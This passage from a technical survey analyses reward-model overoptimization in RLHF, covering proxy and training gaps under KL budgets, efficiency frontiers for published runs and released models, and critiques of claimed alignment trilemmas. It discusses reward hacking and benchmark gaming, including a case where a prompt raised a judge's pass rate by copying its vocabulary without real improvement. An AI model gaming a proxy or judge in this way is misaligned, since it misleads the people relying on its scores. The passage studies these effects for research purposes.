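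Gao and colleagues describe two possible causes of the proxy gap. One is the proxy's failures on unfamiliar text, which they blame for $\beta$ in their formulas. The other is selection for random errors in the proxy, which reduces $\alpha$. In their formula, repeated rounds of fresh comparisons help only with the first. If F's proxy has only independent random errors, as assumed here, less noisy labels would help more than extra rounds. There may also be too few comparisons for any reward model to do much better, as in the data-limited bound of Aouad and colleagues.

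An error in one of the middle levels makes one adjacent gap too large and the other too small by the same amount, so the total does not change. For example, if E's true gain is 2.2, the training gap is 0.8 and the run gap is 0.5. But noise in F's score changes the total. If each run has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between E and F has a standard deviation of 0.28, so noise could explain part of the 0.9 difference but probably not all of it.

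The attainable frontier is the least certain level in this example, because at 8 nats it depends heavily on the upper tail of the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had negative skewness, from −0.75 to −0.22, so their upper tails were shorter than a normal distribution's. If the rewards followed a mirror-image gamma distribution with a skewness of −0.5, the attainable gain at 8 nats would be 2.8. The assumed 3.0 for the exact optimizer would then be impossible, and F's total shortfall would be 1.1 instead of 2.3.

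Two theoretical papers divide errors in a similar way. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates sampling error, reward shift, and the error from estimating and clipping the KL penalty. It bounds the difference between the measured and true objectives for a given policy, so it has no term for poor optimization. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) includes optimization error, alongside concentration and generalization errors. But it measures optimization error relative to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, so a run stuck at a poor stationary point would have no optimization error, while the training gap would include the resulting loss.

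### The same accounting for published runs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues report enough data to partly account for the shortfall in real runs. On their safety task, PPO and GRPO optimized the same reward used to score them, so the proxy gap is zero. The researchers tried 13 settings for each algorithm and recorded each run's highest gain within a KL limit of 9.14 nats.

| Level | Gain within 9.14 nats | Loss from the level above |
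|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | |
| Best trained run (GRPO) | 2.117 | 0.647 |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.033 |
| Median PPO run | 1.698 | 0.386 |

The last two rows separate the algorithm from its tuning. Economists make the same separation when producers use different technologies, drawing one frontier for each group and a "metafrontier" around all the groups. *Operational Research* (2023) describes the distance between a group's frontier and the metafrontier as the group's technology gap. PPO's technology gap is 0.033, while the median PPO run fell more than ten times as far below PPO's best because of its settings and luck. GRPO's median run was only 0.051 below GRPO's best. On this task, GRPO's main advantage over PPO was therefore that it was easier to tune.

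*Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* describes two kinds of metafrontier. One takes the best of the group frontiers, and the other is a single concave boundary around all the producers. The concave version is right for average reward against KL, by the earlier coin-tossing argument.

No trained run avoided the 0.647 loss, but better policies exist within the KL budget. Best-of-N reached 2.722 on the same task, though it used up to 10,000 draws per prompt, which is too much compute for deployment. The size of the loss is less certain, because the estimated limit is least reliable at the end of its range.

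### Why the training gap can be negative

A trained run can have a higher gold reward than the exact optimizer of its proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible responses. The proxy scores two rare, low-quality responses highest. Exact optimization raises the gold reward from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.666, and best-of-8 reaches 0.680.

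Best-of-8 has a divergence of 1.11 nats, calculated from Wahi's probabilities, and the attainable frontier at that divergence is 0.81. The exact optimizer at the same divergence gives the most overrated response 5.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for best-of-8. The proxy gap is 0.14. The training gap is −0.01 because best-of-8 is worse at maximizing the proxy, which in this case improves true quality.

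Real training may have larger effects of this kind. Gao and colleagues note that PPO implicitly penalizes moving far from a recent version of the policy. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one on distance from the initial policy, and they don't know why. Ackermann and colleagues deliberately avoid exact optimization by using a gradient penalty, which relies on a link they derive between how flat the reward is around a trained policy and how accurate the proxy is there. If this works as intended, a run could give up some proxy reward and gain gold reward.

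A negative training gap can also be an artifact. If the best run used a better proxy than the one behind $P(K)$, its advantage comes from the proxy, not from training, so researchers should compare $P(K)$ only with runs that used the same proxy. Noise in the best run's score can also make the gap negative.

If the training gap is small or negative, maximizing the proxy more exactly won't help much. Better preference data, or an algorithm that avoids the regions where the proxy is wrong, would help more.

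### What makes a limit genuine

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use "fundamental limit" for a limit that applies to every algorithm once the reward, the base model and the divergence are fixed. By this standard, $R^*(K)$ is a fundamental limit, but $P(K)$ and $B(K)$ are not.

Changing the base policy changes the limit. In the earlier example of a maths problem that the base policy solves once in 10,000 attempts, always solving it takes 9.2 nats. If extra training on good examples raises the success rate to one in 100, always solving the problem takes only 4.6 nats from the new base policy. But the extra training also moves the model away from the original, so a developer who cares about distance from the original should keep measuring from there.

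The choice of divergence matters just as much. A policy that raises the probability of a response from one in a million to 1% has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so a cap of 10 on chi-squared would forbid it. KL is also only a rough stand-in for the loss of general ability, so a limit of 8 nats is not evidence that exceeding it would damage the model.

A new algorithm can change $B(K)$ but not $R^*(K)$. Suppose a new algorithm trained on the proxy from the eight-run example gains 3.1 at 8 nats. The training gap changes from 0.4 to −0.1, and F's run gap grows from 0.9 to 1.4. F's total shortfall stays at 2.3, because neither F nor the frontier has changed. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the boundary of win rate against KL without reducing overoptimization.

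If a run stays above $R^*(K)$ after repeated measurement, the estimate of the frontier or of the run's KL must be wrong. An example would be a new algorithm that appeared to gain 4.3 at 8 nats and kept that score on fresh prompts.

### A study that could estimate all four levels

Aouad and colleagues' sweep over proxy sizes and data amounts comes closest to the necessary experiment. They already reweighted base-policy responses by proxy scores, which gives $P(K)$, and reweighting the same responses by gold scores would estimate $R^*(K)$. The main part missing from their experiment is policy training.

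A fuller study could work as follows.

1. Train proxies of two sizes on two amounts of data, in all four combinations. Repeat each combination with a fresh set of comparisons, for eight proxies in total.
2. Estimate $R^*(K)$ and each proxy's $P(K)$ from samples of the base policy, at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 nats.
3. Train policies with three algorithms and 12 settings each, using one proxy from each combination. This takes 144 runs.
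4. Choose the best setting for each algorithm and combination on one set of prompts. Retrain it with five new seeds against both proxies in that combination, which takes another 120 runs.
5. Score the retrained policies on new prompts, with both the original gold measure and a second one.

Fixing the KL targets before training prevents badly tuned runs from being judged at larger divergences than good ones. For each target, the researchers would evaluate the last checkpoint whose KL divergence doesn't exceed it. Some of Monteiro Paes and colleagues' runs levelled off or oscillated before reaching the end of the KL range. These runs should stay in the analysis, because a policy doesn't have to use all the divergence it is allowed.

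The targets are low to keep the number of base-policy samples manageable. With normal rewards, the earlier rule for importance sampling implies about 900 responses per prompt at 4 nats and 160,000 at 8. Many real runs move much further than 4 nats, so this study would not describe them directly. Wahi's theoretical limit on how much the difference between proxy and gold reward can grow with KL doesn't fill this gap, because beyond 2 nats it is no tighter than the full range of the proxy's error.

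DPO trains no separate proxy. Its policy exactly optimizes the reward implied by its own probabilities, so using that reward as the proxy would always give a training gap of zero at the policy's own KL. A reward model trained on the same comparisons is a better proxy, but the training gap then also includes any difference in what DPO and the reward model learned from the data.

Proxy quality changes what runs can achieve in practice, so each combination of proxy size and data amount needs its own best-practice frontier. Pooling all the runs, computing efficiency scores and regressing them on proxy size would be unsuitable because, as Simar and Wilson warn, such a regression is meaningful only if the explanatory variable doesn't change what is attainable. Even then, ordinary regression inference fails because the scores are biased estimates. With many different data amounts, the researchers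 could instead estimate a frontier that varies smoothly with the amount, but the estimate at each amount would use only runs with similar amounts. With 200 runs, the effective number at each amount would be on the order of 70.

The two sets of prompts and the second gold measure detect different errors. Wahi points out that new prompts scored by the same judge can reveal memorized cases but not a flaw in the judge, and that a second judge can reveal that flaw but not a problem with the prompts. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

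The researchers can also use the second measure to test the frontier before any training. They would reweight the base policy's responses by the first gold score, sample from the reweighted responses, and ask people to rate the samples. If the ratings stop improving at 2 nats while the gold score keeps rising, the frontier beyond 2 nats mostly reflects the gold model's errors.

### Sample size and cost

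In the stochastic frontier example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12 from seed luck and 0.16 from evaluation. At these levels, detecting a true difference of 0.2 between two algorithms with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 16 seeds for each. Using four times as many test prompts halves the evaluation noise and reduces this to about nine seeds each, and extra prompts are usually much cheaper than extra training runs.

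With those extra prompts, five seeds are enough to detect a difference of about 0.26 on a single proxy. If the difference is the same for all eight proxies, the 40 retrained policies for each algorithm are enough to detect an average difference of about 0.09. The proxy gap is harder to study because the design has only two proxies for each combination of size and data. More training seeds would not fix this, so in a study mainly about preference data, the budget should go to more proxies.

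The 264 training runs would probably cost the most. That is almost three times the 92 runs Monteiro Paes and colleagues report in their sweeps. The base-policy samples cost less because about a million responses would cover 128 prompts, researchers can generate them in parallel, and every proxy can reuse them. Human ratings are affordable if people judge only a few policies. For example, 300 responses from each of 12 policies would take 3,600 ratings.

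## Comparisons of released models and checkpoints

Researchers running a controlled study must be able to choose the proxies, settings and seeds, but outsiders who study released models see only what developers chose to publish. They usually can't measure KL divergence either, so they use a resource they can look up, such as training compute or price. This gives them best-practice frontiers against that resource, which can help buyers and planners but don't estimate $R^*(K)$.

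### A high quantile in place of the maximum

The largest such study is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They ask what benchmark score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after fine-tuning and other post-training. Their data cover six benchmarks and combine existing scores for about 5,000 models with their own evaluations of more than 2,000.

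For each benchmark, they fit the 98th percentile of scores as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. The fit minimizes the "pinball loss", which adds 0.98 for every unit by which a model's score lies above the curve and 0.02 for every unit below, so about 2% of models end up above the curve. At $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, the curves reach 0.83 on an instruction-following test (IFEval), 0.56 on a knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) and 0.54 on hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5).

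Zhang and colleagues avoid the maximum partly because it rises with the number of models people train, even if the models don't improve. A single outlier can also determine the maximum. A derivative of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best derivative of the same base scored 0.36. A free disposal hull would pass through the 0.83 score. The 98th percentile is more like an order-$m$ frontier, since the best of 34 randomly chosen models would exceed it about half the time.

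A quantile does not separate noise from inefficiency, because evaluation noise spreads the scores and raises the 98th percentile. The quantile also depends on which models are submitted. Adding many weak models would lower the curve but would not move a data envelopment analysis (DEA) boundary.

To check whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues split the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each curve on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a useless curve drawn above every model would cover 100% and miss by only 2 points, slightly less than the average error of 2.2 points across all six benchmarks.

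The pinball loss is more informative because it also penalizes a curve that is too high. On later models it averaged 0.0049 for the S-shaped curve and 0.0062 for a flat line that ignores compute. If scores averaged 0.4, a line at the top of the scale would have a loss of about 0.012. Compute therefore helps predict attainable scores, but the curve's shape is estimated from fewer distinct compute values than there are models. In the last period, 17 base models account for more than 1,100 of the models, and all derivatives of a base share its pretraining compute.

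Mathematics was the main exception to this stability. In a related fit that includes release date, the estimated 98th percentile score for 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Level 5 rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end, compared with a rise from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. The early mathematics boundary was therefore far below what models of that size could later score.

### The cheapest correct answer

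Erol and colleagues measured cost in money instead of compute. They compared ten models released up to early 2025, always with a human expert as the fallback. For problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the expected cost of a correct answer was \$15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B available and \$2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini available.

They also removed whole families of models to see which ones the frontier depended on. Reasoning models lowered the frontier cost by 81% on AIME but did not lower it on two-digit addition, where small, cheap models lowered it by 93.5%. Taking a majority vote over three or four answers did not lower the frontier on any of the six datasets.

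The reported halving times, 2.6 months for the MATH-500 problems and 7.1 for AIME, apply only to the part of the fitted curve above the floor it decays towards. The data span just nine months, so the AIME figure describes little more than one halving.

The frontier averages the cost of the cheapest option for each problem. A user could reach it only by knowing in advance which model is cheapest for each one. Taking the minimum also favors models whose costs were underestimated by chance. In a constructed example, ten identical models each charge \$1 per attempt and solve a problem half the time, so a correct answer costs \$2 on average. If a researcher estimates each success rate from ten attempts, the lowest of the ten estimated costs averages \$1.38. Adding models would appear to cut costs even if none of them was better. Chance is not enough to explain the sevenfold gap on AIME, but it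 may explain small late movements in the frontier. Erol and colleagues cite the stochastic frontier model of Aigner and colleagues, but their frontier has no noise term.

### DEA with prices, energy and water

Researchers first applied data envelopment analysis (DEA) to language models in 2022, comparing the resource demands of 14 models with their performance. Later applications show how much the results depend on the choice of inputs and the assumed returns to scale.

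*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) applies the constant-returns version to the price and quality of 318 models. Only two are efficient, both from the company Liquid and priced at \$0.01 per million tokens. The average score is 0.087, which in the study's interpretation means that the typical model costs 11.5 times its frontier price.

The assumption of constant returns makes that conclusion almost unavoidable, as it did for the eight constructed runs. A \$1 model would need 100 times the quality of an efficient \$0.01 model to count as efficient. The study attributes Anthropic's score of 0.04 and OpenAI's 0.12 to premium pricing, but nearly any expensive model would score badly by this method.

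*CP-Agent* (2026) compares methods of solving programming problems and uses variable returns to scale, which is the better choice. The input is the average cost per problem, and the output is the share of problems solved at the first attempt. DEA's assumption that any average of two methods is achievable holds exactly here, because choosing between the methods at random averages both their costs and their success rates.

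In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) rank 30 models by intelligence relative to environmental impact, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in first place. They use cross-efficiency, which scores each model with the input weights that favor it most and with the weights that favor each of the other models.

The output is a composite of benchmark scores, and the inputs are energy per query and four properties of the data centre: its energy overhead, two measures of water use per unit of energy, and the carbon intensity of its electricity. Those four are the same for every model that a provider runs in the same cloud, so the ranking partly reflects differences between data centres. The energy overhead counts twice because the energy estimate already includes it.

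The energy figures are also uncertain, because providers don't disclose their hardware. Jegham and colleagues infer the hardware from speed and assume that each machine handles eight queries at once. For a long query to OpenAI's o3, they estimate 39 watt-hours with a standard deviation of 20, but DEA treats such an input as exact.

### Joining the undominated checkpoints

Other studies plot two goals against each other and draw a line through the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, ask whether training a model to favor or reject one human value disturbs its other values. They measure how training changes the model's judgements on thousands of scenarios, correlate the changes across ten broad values, and summarize the size of the correlations in one number, the tax, which is higher when the values move together more.

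Two runs trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to put less weight on the value "power", one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates example answers, and the other with DPO. Six checkpoints from each run were evaluated. DPO's three undominated checkpoints had gains of −0.005, 0.120 and 0.125 on the target value, with taxes of 0.122, 0.126 and 0.131 respectively.

The neighboring taxes differ by only 0.004 and 0.005. Chen and Shen give no error bars for these checkpoints, but when they resampled the scenarios in a separate experiment with prompts, the tax had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. Another draw of scenarios could easily change which checkpoints are undominated. The lines between checkpoints don't represent attainable policies, because the tax depends on correlations, so a random mixture of two checkpoints need not have their average tax.

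The two methods shared a learning rate and most other settings, so the comparison is fair at those settings. But a rate that suits SFT may suit DPO badly, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank if each were tuned equally well. The ranking also changed with the target. Averaged over checkpoints, DPO gained more on power (0.093, against −0.011 for SFT), while SFT gained more on "stimulation" (0.253, against 0.081 for DPO). Chen and Shen ran each method once per target, so they can describe the paths of those runs but can't establish a frontier for either method.

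In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that their method, CAST, pushes the frontier between safety and general ability outward. Before training, CAST scores each attention head, a small unit inside the network. A head scores high if safety training and general ability pull its weights in opposite directions and switching it off hurts ability more than safety. CAST then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. It can be combined with PCGrad, which removes the part of each training update that conflicts with general ability.

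Cai and colleagues say that this combination dominates both full fine-tuning and full PCGrad on all three models they tested, but their averages support that in only one of six comparisons. Each pair in the table gives general ability and then safety, in percent. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how far CAST's ability lies above a DEA boundary at the same safety. The boundary uses the untrained model and every run that did not select the low-scoring heads.

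| Model | CAST with PCGrad | PCGrad on all heads | Fine-tuning on all heads | Outward shift in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.80 / 89.65 | 59.71 / 89.76 | 36.78 / 90.61 | 2.5 |
| Qwen | 74.17 / 80.38 | 74.14 / 77.04 | 49.91 / 88.67 | 7.0 |
| Mistral | 36.52 / 65.37 | 38.59 / 58.94 | 26.07 / 73.03 | 0.4 |

Qwen's CAST run is the only CAST run that beats full PCGrad on both goals, and its margin in ability is 0.03 points. No CAST run beats full fine-tuning on both. A method can still extend the frontier without beating its rivals on both goals, and the last column suggests that CAST does this for Llama and Qwen. For Mistral the shift is tiny, and PCGrad on randomly chosen heads did about as well as CAST, at 35.76 and 65.86.

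The figures are means over three seeds, and the tables give no spread, so readers can't tell whether 0.4 or even 2.5 points exceeds the noise. Cai and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout. Full fine-tuning cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 87.4% to 20.8%, which suggests the rate was too high for training all the heads at once. A lower rate might have kept much of that ability and reduced the apparent shift.

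### A frontier derived from an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a frontier between safety and capability from geometry instead of fitting one to runs. The theory assumes that a network's internal state at some layer is a vector, that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and a capability to another, and that training shifts the state by a vector of length at most $B$. The safety gain $\Delta_S$ and the capability change $\Delta_C$ are the parts of the shift that lie along the two directions. If the angle between them is $\alpha$, the largest safety gain for a given capability change is

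$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

The first term is the safety that comes with the capability change. That change uses part of the allowed length, and the square root is the length left for a shift perpendicular to the capability. A fraction $\sin\alpha$ of this remaining length counts towards safety.

The limit $B$ stands in for a KL budget $K$. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length of the shift, so $B$ grows with the square root of $K$. When rewards are normally distributed, the attainable gain grows at the same rate.

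Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as $\cos^2\alpha$. The table applies the equation with $B=1$.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the highest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Young describes an angle near zero as the hard case, where any safety gain reduces capability by almost as much, but the equation implies that safety and capability rise together at 0° and trade off at 180°. Squaring the cosine gives both angles the same tax rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether safety training would improve a capability or damage it.

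Even at 90°, the two goals still trade off because they share the same budget. A shift that improves both equally gains 0.71 on each, while a shift devoted to one gains 1 on that goal.

The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Part of the tax reflects real overlap between the tasks and stays constant. The rest arises because a network has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. For $m$ unrelated capabilities pointing in random directions, this second part is about $m/d$ in a network of width $d$, so doubling the width halves it. With 100 capabilities and a width of 4,096, it is about 0.024.

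Several of the theory's assumptions could fail. Representing safety may take more than one direction, and the directions may rotate during training. KL may also be far more sensitive to some shifts than to others, although Young shows that the same equation holds after a suitable rescaling of the space. The theory describes average behavior near the starting model, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks or large changes.

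Young reports no experiment and does not count earlier findings that fit the theory as evidence for it. Young proposes measuring the directions before training and tracking each task's tax rate across model sizes. A more demanding test would keep the sign of the cosine and use it to predict which benchmarks will rise or fall. Researchers would then fine-tune the model to several KL divergences with more than one method. A result clearly outside the predicted curve would count against the theory. So would large losses on tasks with positive cosines in a run that reached the highest safety gain. A result inside the curve would mean little, because poor training could also produce it.

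### Two scores can rise together and still compete

Correlating two scores across released models can miss a trade-off if the models had different resources. Models that are better at one thing may usually be better at the other, even though the two goals compete. Van Noordwijk and de Jong described this problem in biology in 1986. Animals that find more food can both survive longer and have more offspring, even though each animal has to divide its food between the two.

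In a constructed example, four models divide their resources between two goals.

| Model | Resources | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

At each resource level the two scores have a fixed sum, so the correlation within each pair is −1. Across all four models, each score averages 0.75. The products of the two scores' deviations from that average sum to 0.15, and each score's squared deviations sum to 0.35, so the overall correlation is 0.15/0.35, or +0.43.

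The sign of the correlation depends on whether models differ more in how many units they have or in how they divide them. If C and D had 1.2 units and divided them in the same proportions, the overall correlation would be −0.66, and it would change sign at about 1.5 units. Pretraining compute varies far more than that among released models, so we should expect a positive correlation between their scores whether or not the goals compete.

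Pooling models also distorts the frontier. C and D each beat A and B on both scores, so a frontier drawn through all four models would make A and B look inefficient, even though neither could do better on one goal with one unit without losing on the other. Comparing models with equal pretraining compute, as Zhang and colleagues do, removes part of the problem. These models can still differ in data quality and in how much their developers spent on post-training, which few developers disclose.

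### What released models leave out

A researcher can place a released model on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence only with the model's base policy, its divergence from that policy, and a measure of quality that the developer did not optimize, and often all three are missing.

Many developers release only the final model. Even when they also release the pretrained model, reward optimization may have started from a fine-tuned version that they did not release. In that case, measuring from the pretrained model counts changes from the earlier fine-tuning as effects of reward optimization.

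Calculating the divergence requires the probabilities that each model assigns to the same responses. Researchers can compute these from published weights, but an interface that returns only text does not provide them. Models from different families also need separate frontiers because their base policies differ.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for gold reward because developers can train towards them. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition scored higher on it than expected from their results on an older mathematics test. Across 90 models, they found a small increase that was not statistically significant ($p=0.15$), and they don't rule out modest contamination.

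Open-weight models could partly fill these gaps. The data for early 2025 alone include 197 derivatives of Llama 3 8B. A researcher could measure each one's KL divergence from the published base on a common set of prompts, have people rate new responses, and draw a free disposal hull of rated quality against KL divergence. These are the right axes for the frontier, but the derivatives come from different training recipes with unequal tuning, so the hull would show only the best that this group achieved.

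## Claimed trilemmas: what each argument establishes

Comparing released models can't prove that goals must conflict, because a better recipe might beat every model in the comparison on every goal. Several researchers have instead tried to prove by argument that there is a trilemma, meaning that three desirable properties cannot all hold together. Their arguments differ widely in what they rule out, and some rule out very little.

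### Thresholds, slopes and costs

Suppose each goal has a score between 0 and 1. The word "trilemma" then covers three different claims about the scores.

- A threshold claim is that some combination of scores is out of reach, such as 0.995 on all three goals.
- A slope claim is that the goals trade off everywhere on the frontier, so the best attainable score on one goal falls whenever the score on another rises.
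- A cost claim is that the data or computation needed to reach some combination grows very quickly with the size of the problem, at least in the hardest cases.

A threshold claim can be true when a slope claim is false. In a constructed example, the three scores can't add up to more than 2.97, and nothing else limits them, so no policy can score above 0.99 on all three goals. But a policy that scores 0.95 on the first two can still score 1 on the third, and raising the first score to 0.96 doesn't change that. The trade-off starts only when the total reaches 2.97.

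The claims also differ in what they imply about a finite set of training runs. One policy that scored 0.995 on every goal, measured without error, would refute the threshold claim in the example. A slope claim is harder to refute because it describes only the frontier. If one run beats another on all three goals, the worse run may have been inefficient, so testing the claim requires runs close to the frontier. A worst-case cost claim describes how cost grows over ever larger problems, so it implies nothing about a finite set of runs unless it comes with constants.

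### Objectives that disagree on some cases

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves a lower bound on the combined loss across any three objectives. Suppose their best responses differ on a share $\alpha$ of cases, and on those cases each objective's best response beats every alternative by at least $m$. Then the three objectives together lose at least $\alpha m$, compared with each getting its own best response every time.

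The proof appears to support twice that loss. On a case where all three best responses are different, let a policy choose them with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Objective $i$ loses at least $m$ whenever the policy chooses something else, so its expected loss is at least $(1-p_i)m$. The total is at least

$$(3-p_1-p_2-p_3)\,m\;\ge\;2m,$$

because the probabilities add up to at most 1. Averaged over all cases, the loss is at least $2\alpha m$. The weaker bound of $\alpha m$ is the right one if two of the objectives may share a best response. An appendix extends the result to $k$ objectives with a factor of $k$, which looks one too high, since a single objective has nothing to conflict with.

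With $\alpha=0.05$ and $m=0.3$, the stated bound is 0.015 and the stronger one is 0.03. If each objective could otherwise score 1, a total loss of 0.03 limits the total score to 2.97 in the constructed example. A developer whose system loses 0.1 on each objective, or 0.3 in total, might therefore remove nine tenths of the loss before the conflict limited further improvement.

The unavoidable loss can be larger than the bound, because $m$ is the smallest margin. But suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one response is best for all three objectives in the other 95% of cases. A policy can then satisfy one objective completely and lose at most 1 on each of the other two in the 5% of cases with a conflict, so the unavoidable loss is at most 0.10. If conflicts are rare, the average trade-off is small even if each conflict is severe.

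The bound is hard to apply directly to a language model. Among millions of possible responses, some alternative is nearly always almost as good as the best one, so $m$ is close to zero and the bound is useless. A developer could group responses into a few types, such as complying, refusing and complying with a warning, and estimate $\alpha$ and $m$ for those. The bound also allows any amount of KL divergence. A KL cap adds a separate source of conflict because the objectives must then share a limited amount of divergence, as in Young's geometric model.

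### Misleading feedback

Gaikwad's other main result concerns annotators who tend to prefer the worse of two responses on a share $\alpha$ of cases. The learner doesn't know which response is better there. It could be in either of two possible worlds, with the good and bad responses swapped, and it has $n$ comparisons to find out which. In at least one world, its expected loss is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},$$

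where $\kappa$ is the KL divergence between the labels the two worlds produce on one misleading case. For the bound to hold, $\gamma$ has to be the loss, averaged over all cases, from using the policy that suits the other world.

An earlier version defined $\gamma$ differently, with the two responses having rewards of $1/2+\gamma$ and $1/2-\gamma$ on the misleading cases. It claimed a minimum loss of $\gamma/5$ for any $\alpha$ up to 1/4, provided $n$ is small enough. That can't be right for $\alpha=0.05$, because choosing wrongly in every misleading case gives a loss of only $2\alpha\gamma$, or $0.1\gamma$.

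The newer bound falls quickly as data accumulate. Suppose $\alpha=0.05$ and the bias is 0.1, so annotators pick the better response 40% of the time on the misleading cases. Then $\kappa$ is 0.081 nats. The bound is $0.25\gamma$ with no comparisons and about $0.004\gamma$ after 1,000 comparisons, about 50 of which are on misleading cases.

The loss in practice could be larger, because the bound describes the best possible learner, which can use the fact that the labels are reversed to correct them. An ordinary reward model treats the labels as correct, so more comparisons make it favor the wrong response more strongly, and its loss approaches the full $\gamma$. The theorem doesn't measure the loss caused by treating reversed labels as correct.

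Gaikwad also proves that the learner can close the gap if an "oracle" flags the misleading cases. But the proof in the earlier version assumes that labels on flagged cases still favor the better response, which contradicts the assumption behind the lower bound. If the labels are reversed, a flag helps only a learner that knows to reverse them or can get better labels for those cases.

### An earlier trilemma about optimization

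An earlier version also states a different trilemma, in which strong optimization, perfect capture of human values and generalization to any new distribution of prompts supposedly cannot all coexist. The proof relies on a lower bound on how much the proxy overstates true value, which grows without limit in proportion to the optimization strength $\beta$ (equal to $1/\lambda$ for the tilted policy).

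If rewards are bounded, the overstatement cannot grow linearly with $\beta$ indefinitely. As $\beta$ increases, the tilted policy concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy scores, and the overstatement levels off. For the proxy that swaps the top two of four responses, the overstatement is 0 under the base policy and 0.41 at $\beta=1$, and it never exceeds 1. Gaikwad derives the linear growth only for limited $\beta$, but then applies it as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

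The separate part of the proof that covers a perfect proxy also fails. Generalization supposedly must break down because the gap on new prompts is at least $-c$ times the distance between the two distributions, for some constant $c$. But this lower bound is negative, so the gap could still be zero. Overoptimization and poor generalization are real problems, but this argument doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

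Gaikwad also makes a slope claim about helpfulness, harmlessness and faithfulness: "Any attempt to improve two erodes the third." He presents it as a recurring pattern rather than a theorem and illustrates it with a plot from a simplified experiment. Taken literally, the claim covers inefficient systems as well as those on the frontier, so a single training run that improved all three would refute it. The third version of the paper describes experimental protocols but reports no results.

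### Representativeness, tractability and robustness

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a cost claim. They say that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, resist attacks and changes of circumstance, and remain affordable to train. For a global population, they put the cost of combining the first two at

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\kappa\,2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2 n\,\delta}\right)$$

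operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context, $n$ appears to be the population size, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the permitted errors in representativeness and robustness. They call this a proved result but give no proof of it.

The definitions are much weaker than the ordinary meanings of the words. A policy is $\varepsilon$-representative if the reward model's estimate of its average value to the population is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average. This does not protect minorities. A policy can meet the definition even if half the population loves it and half hates it, or if everybody hates it, as long as the estimate is that accurate.

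Estimating an average also takes relatively few people. If values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate one policy's average value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Comparing a million candidate policies at that accuracy takes about 88,000 people if each rates every policy. Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation needs $10^7$ to $10^8$ samples. A stricter definition could require that many, since estimating the average separately for each of 1,000 groups would take about 18 million ratings, but the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of groups, not exponentially.

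The definition of robustness has a similar problem. A policy is $\delta$-robust if its average value stays above some minimum for a share $1-\delta$ of randomly drawn perturbations. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as performance under worst-case perturbations, and they argue for intractability by minimizing over every possible perturbation, a much harder standard. Under the definition as written, 3,000 random perturbations without a failure would give 95% confidence that $\delta$ is below 0.001. Finding a policy that passes could still take a lot of computation, but the definitions don't imply that the amount is exponential.

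Exponential growth arises if every combination of context features can have its own unrelated preferences. Fifty yes-or-no features give about $10^{15}$ combinations, and a learner would have to ask about each one. If each feature instead shifts preferences by a fixed amount, about 50 numbers describe the preferences for every combination. Real preferences are somewhere in between, since people's judgements in one context help predict their judgements in others. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings.

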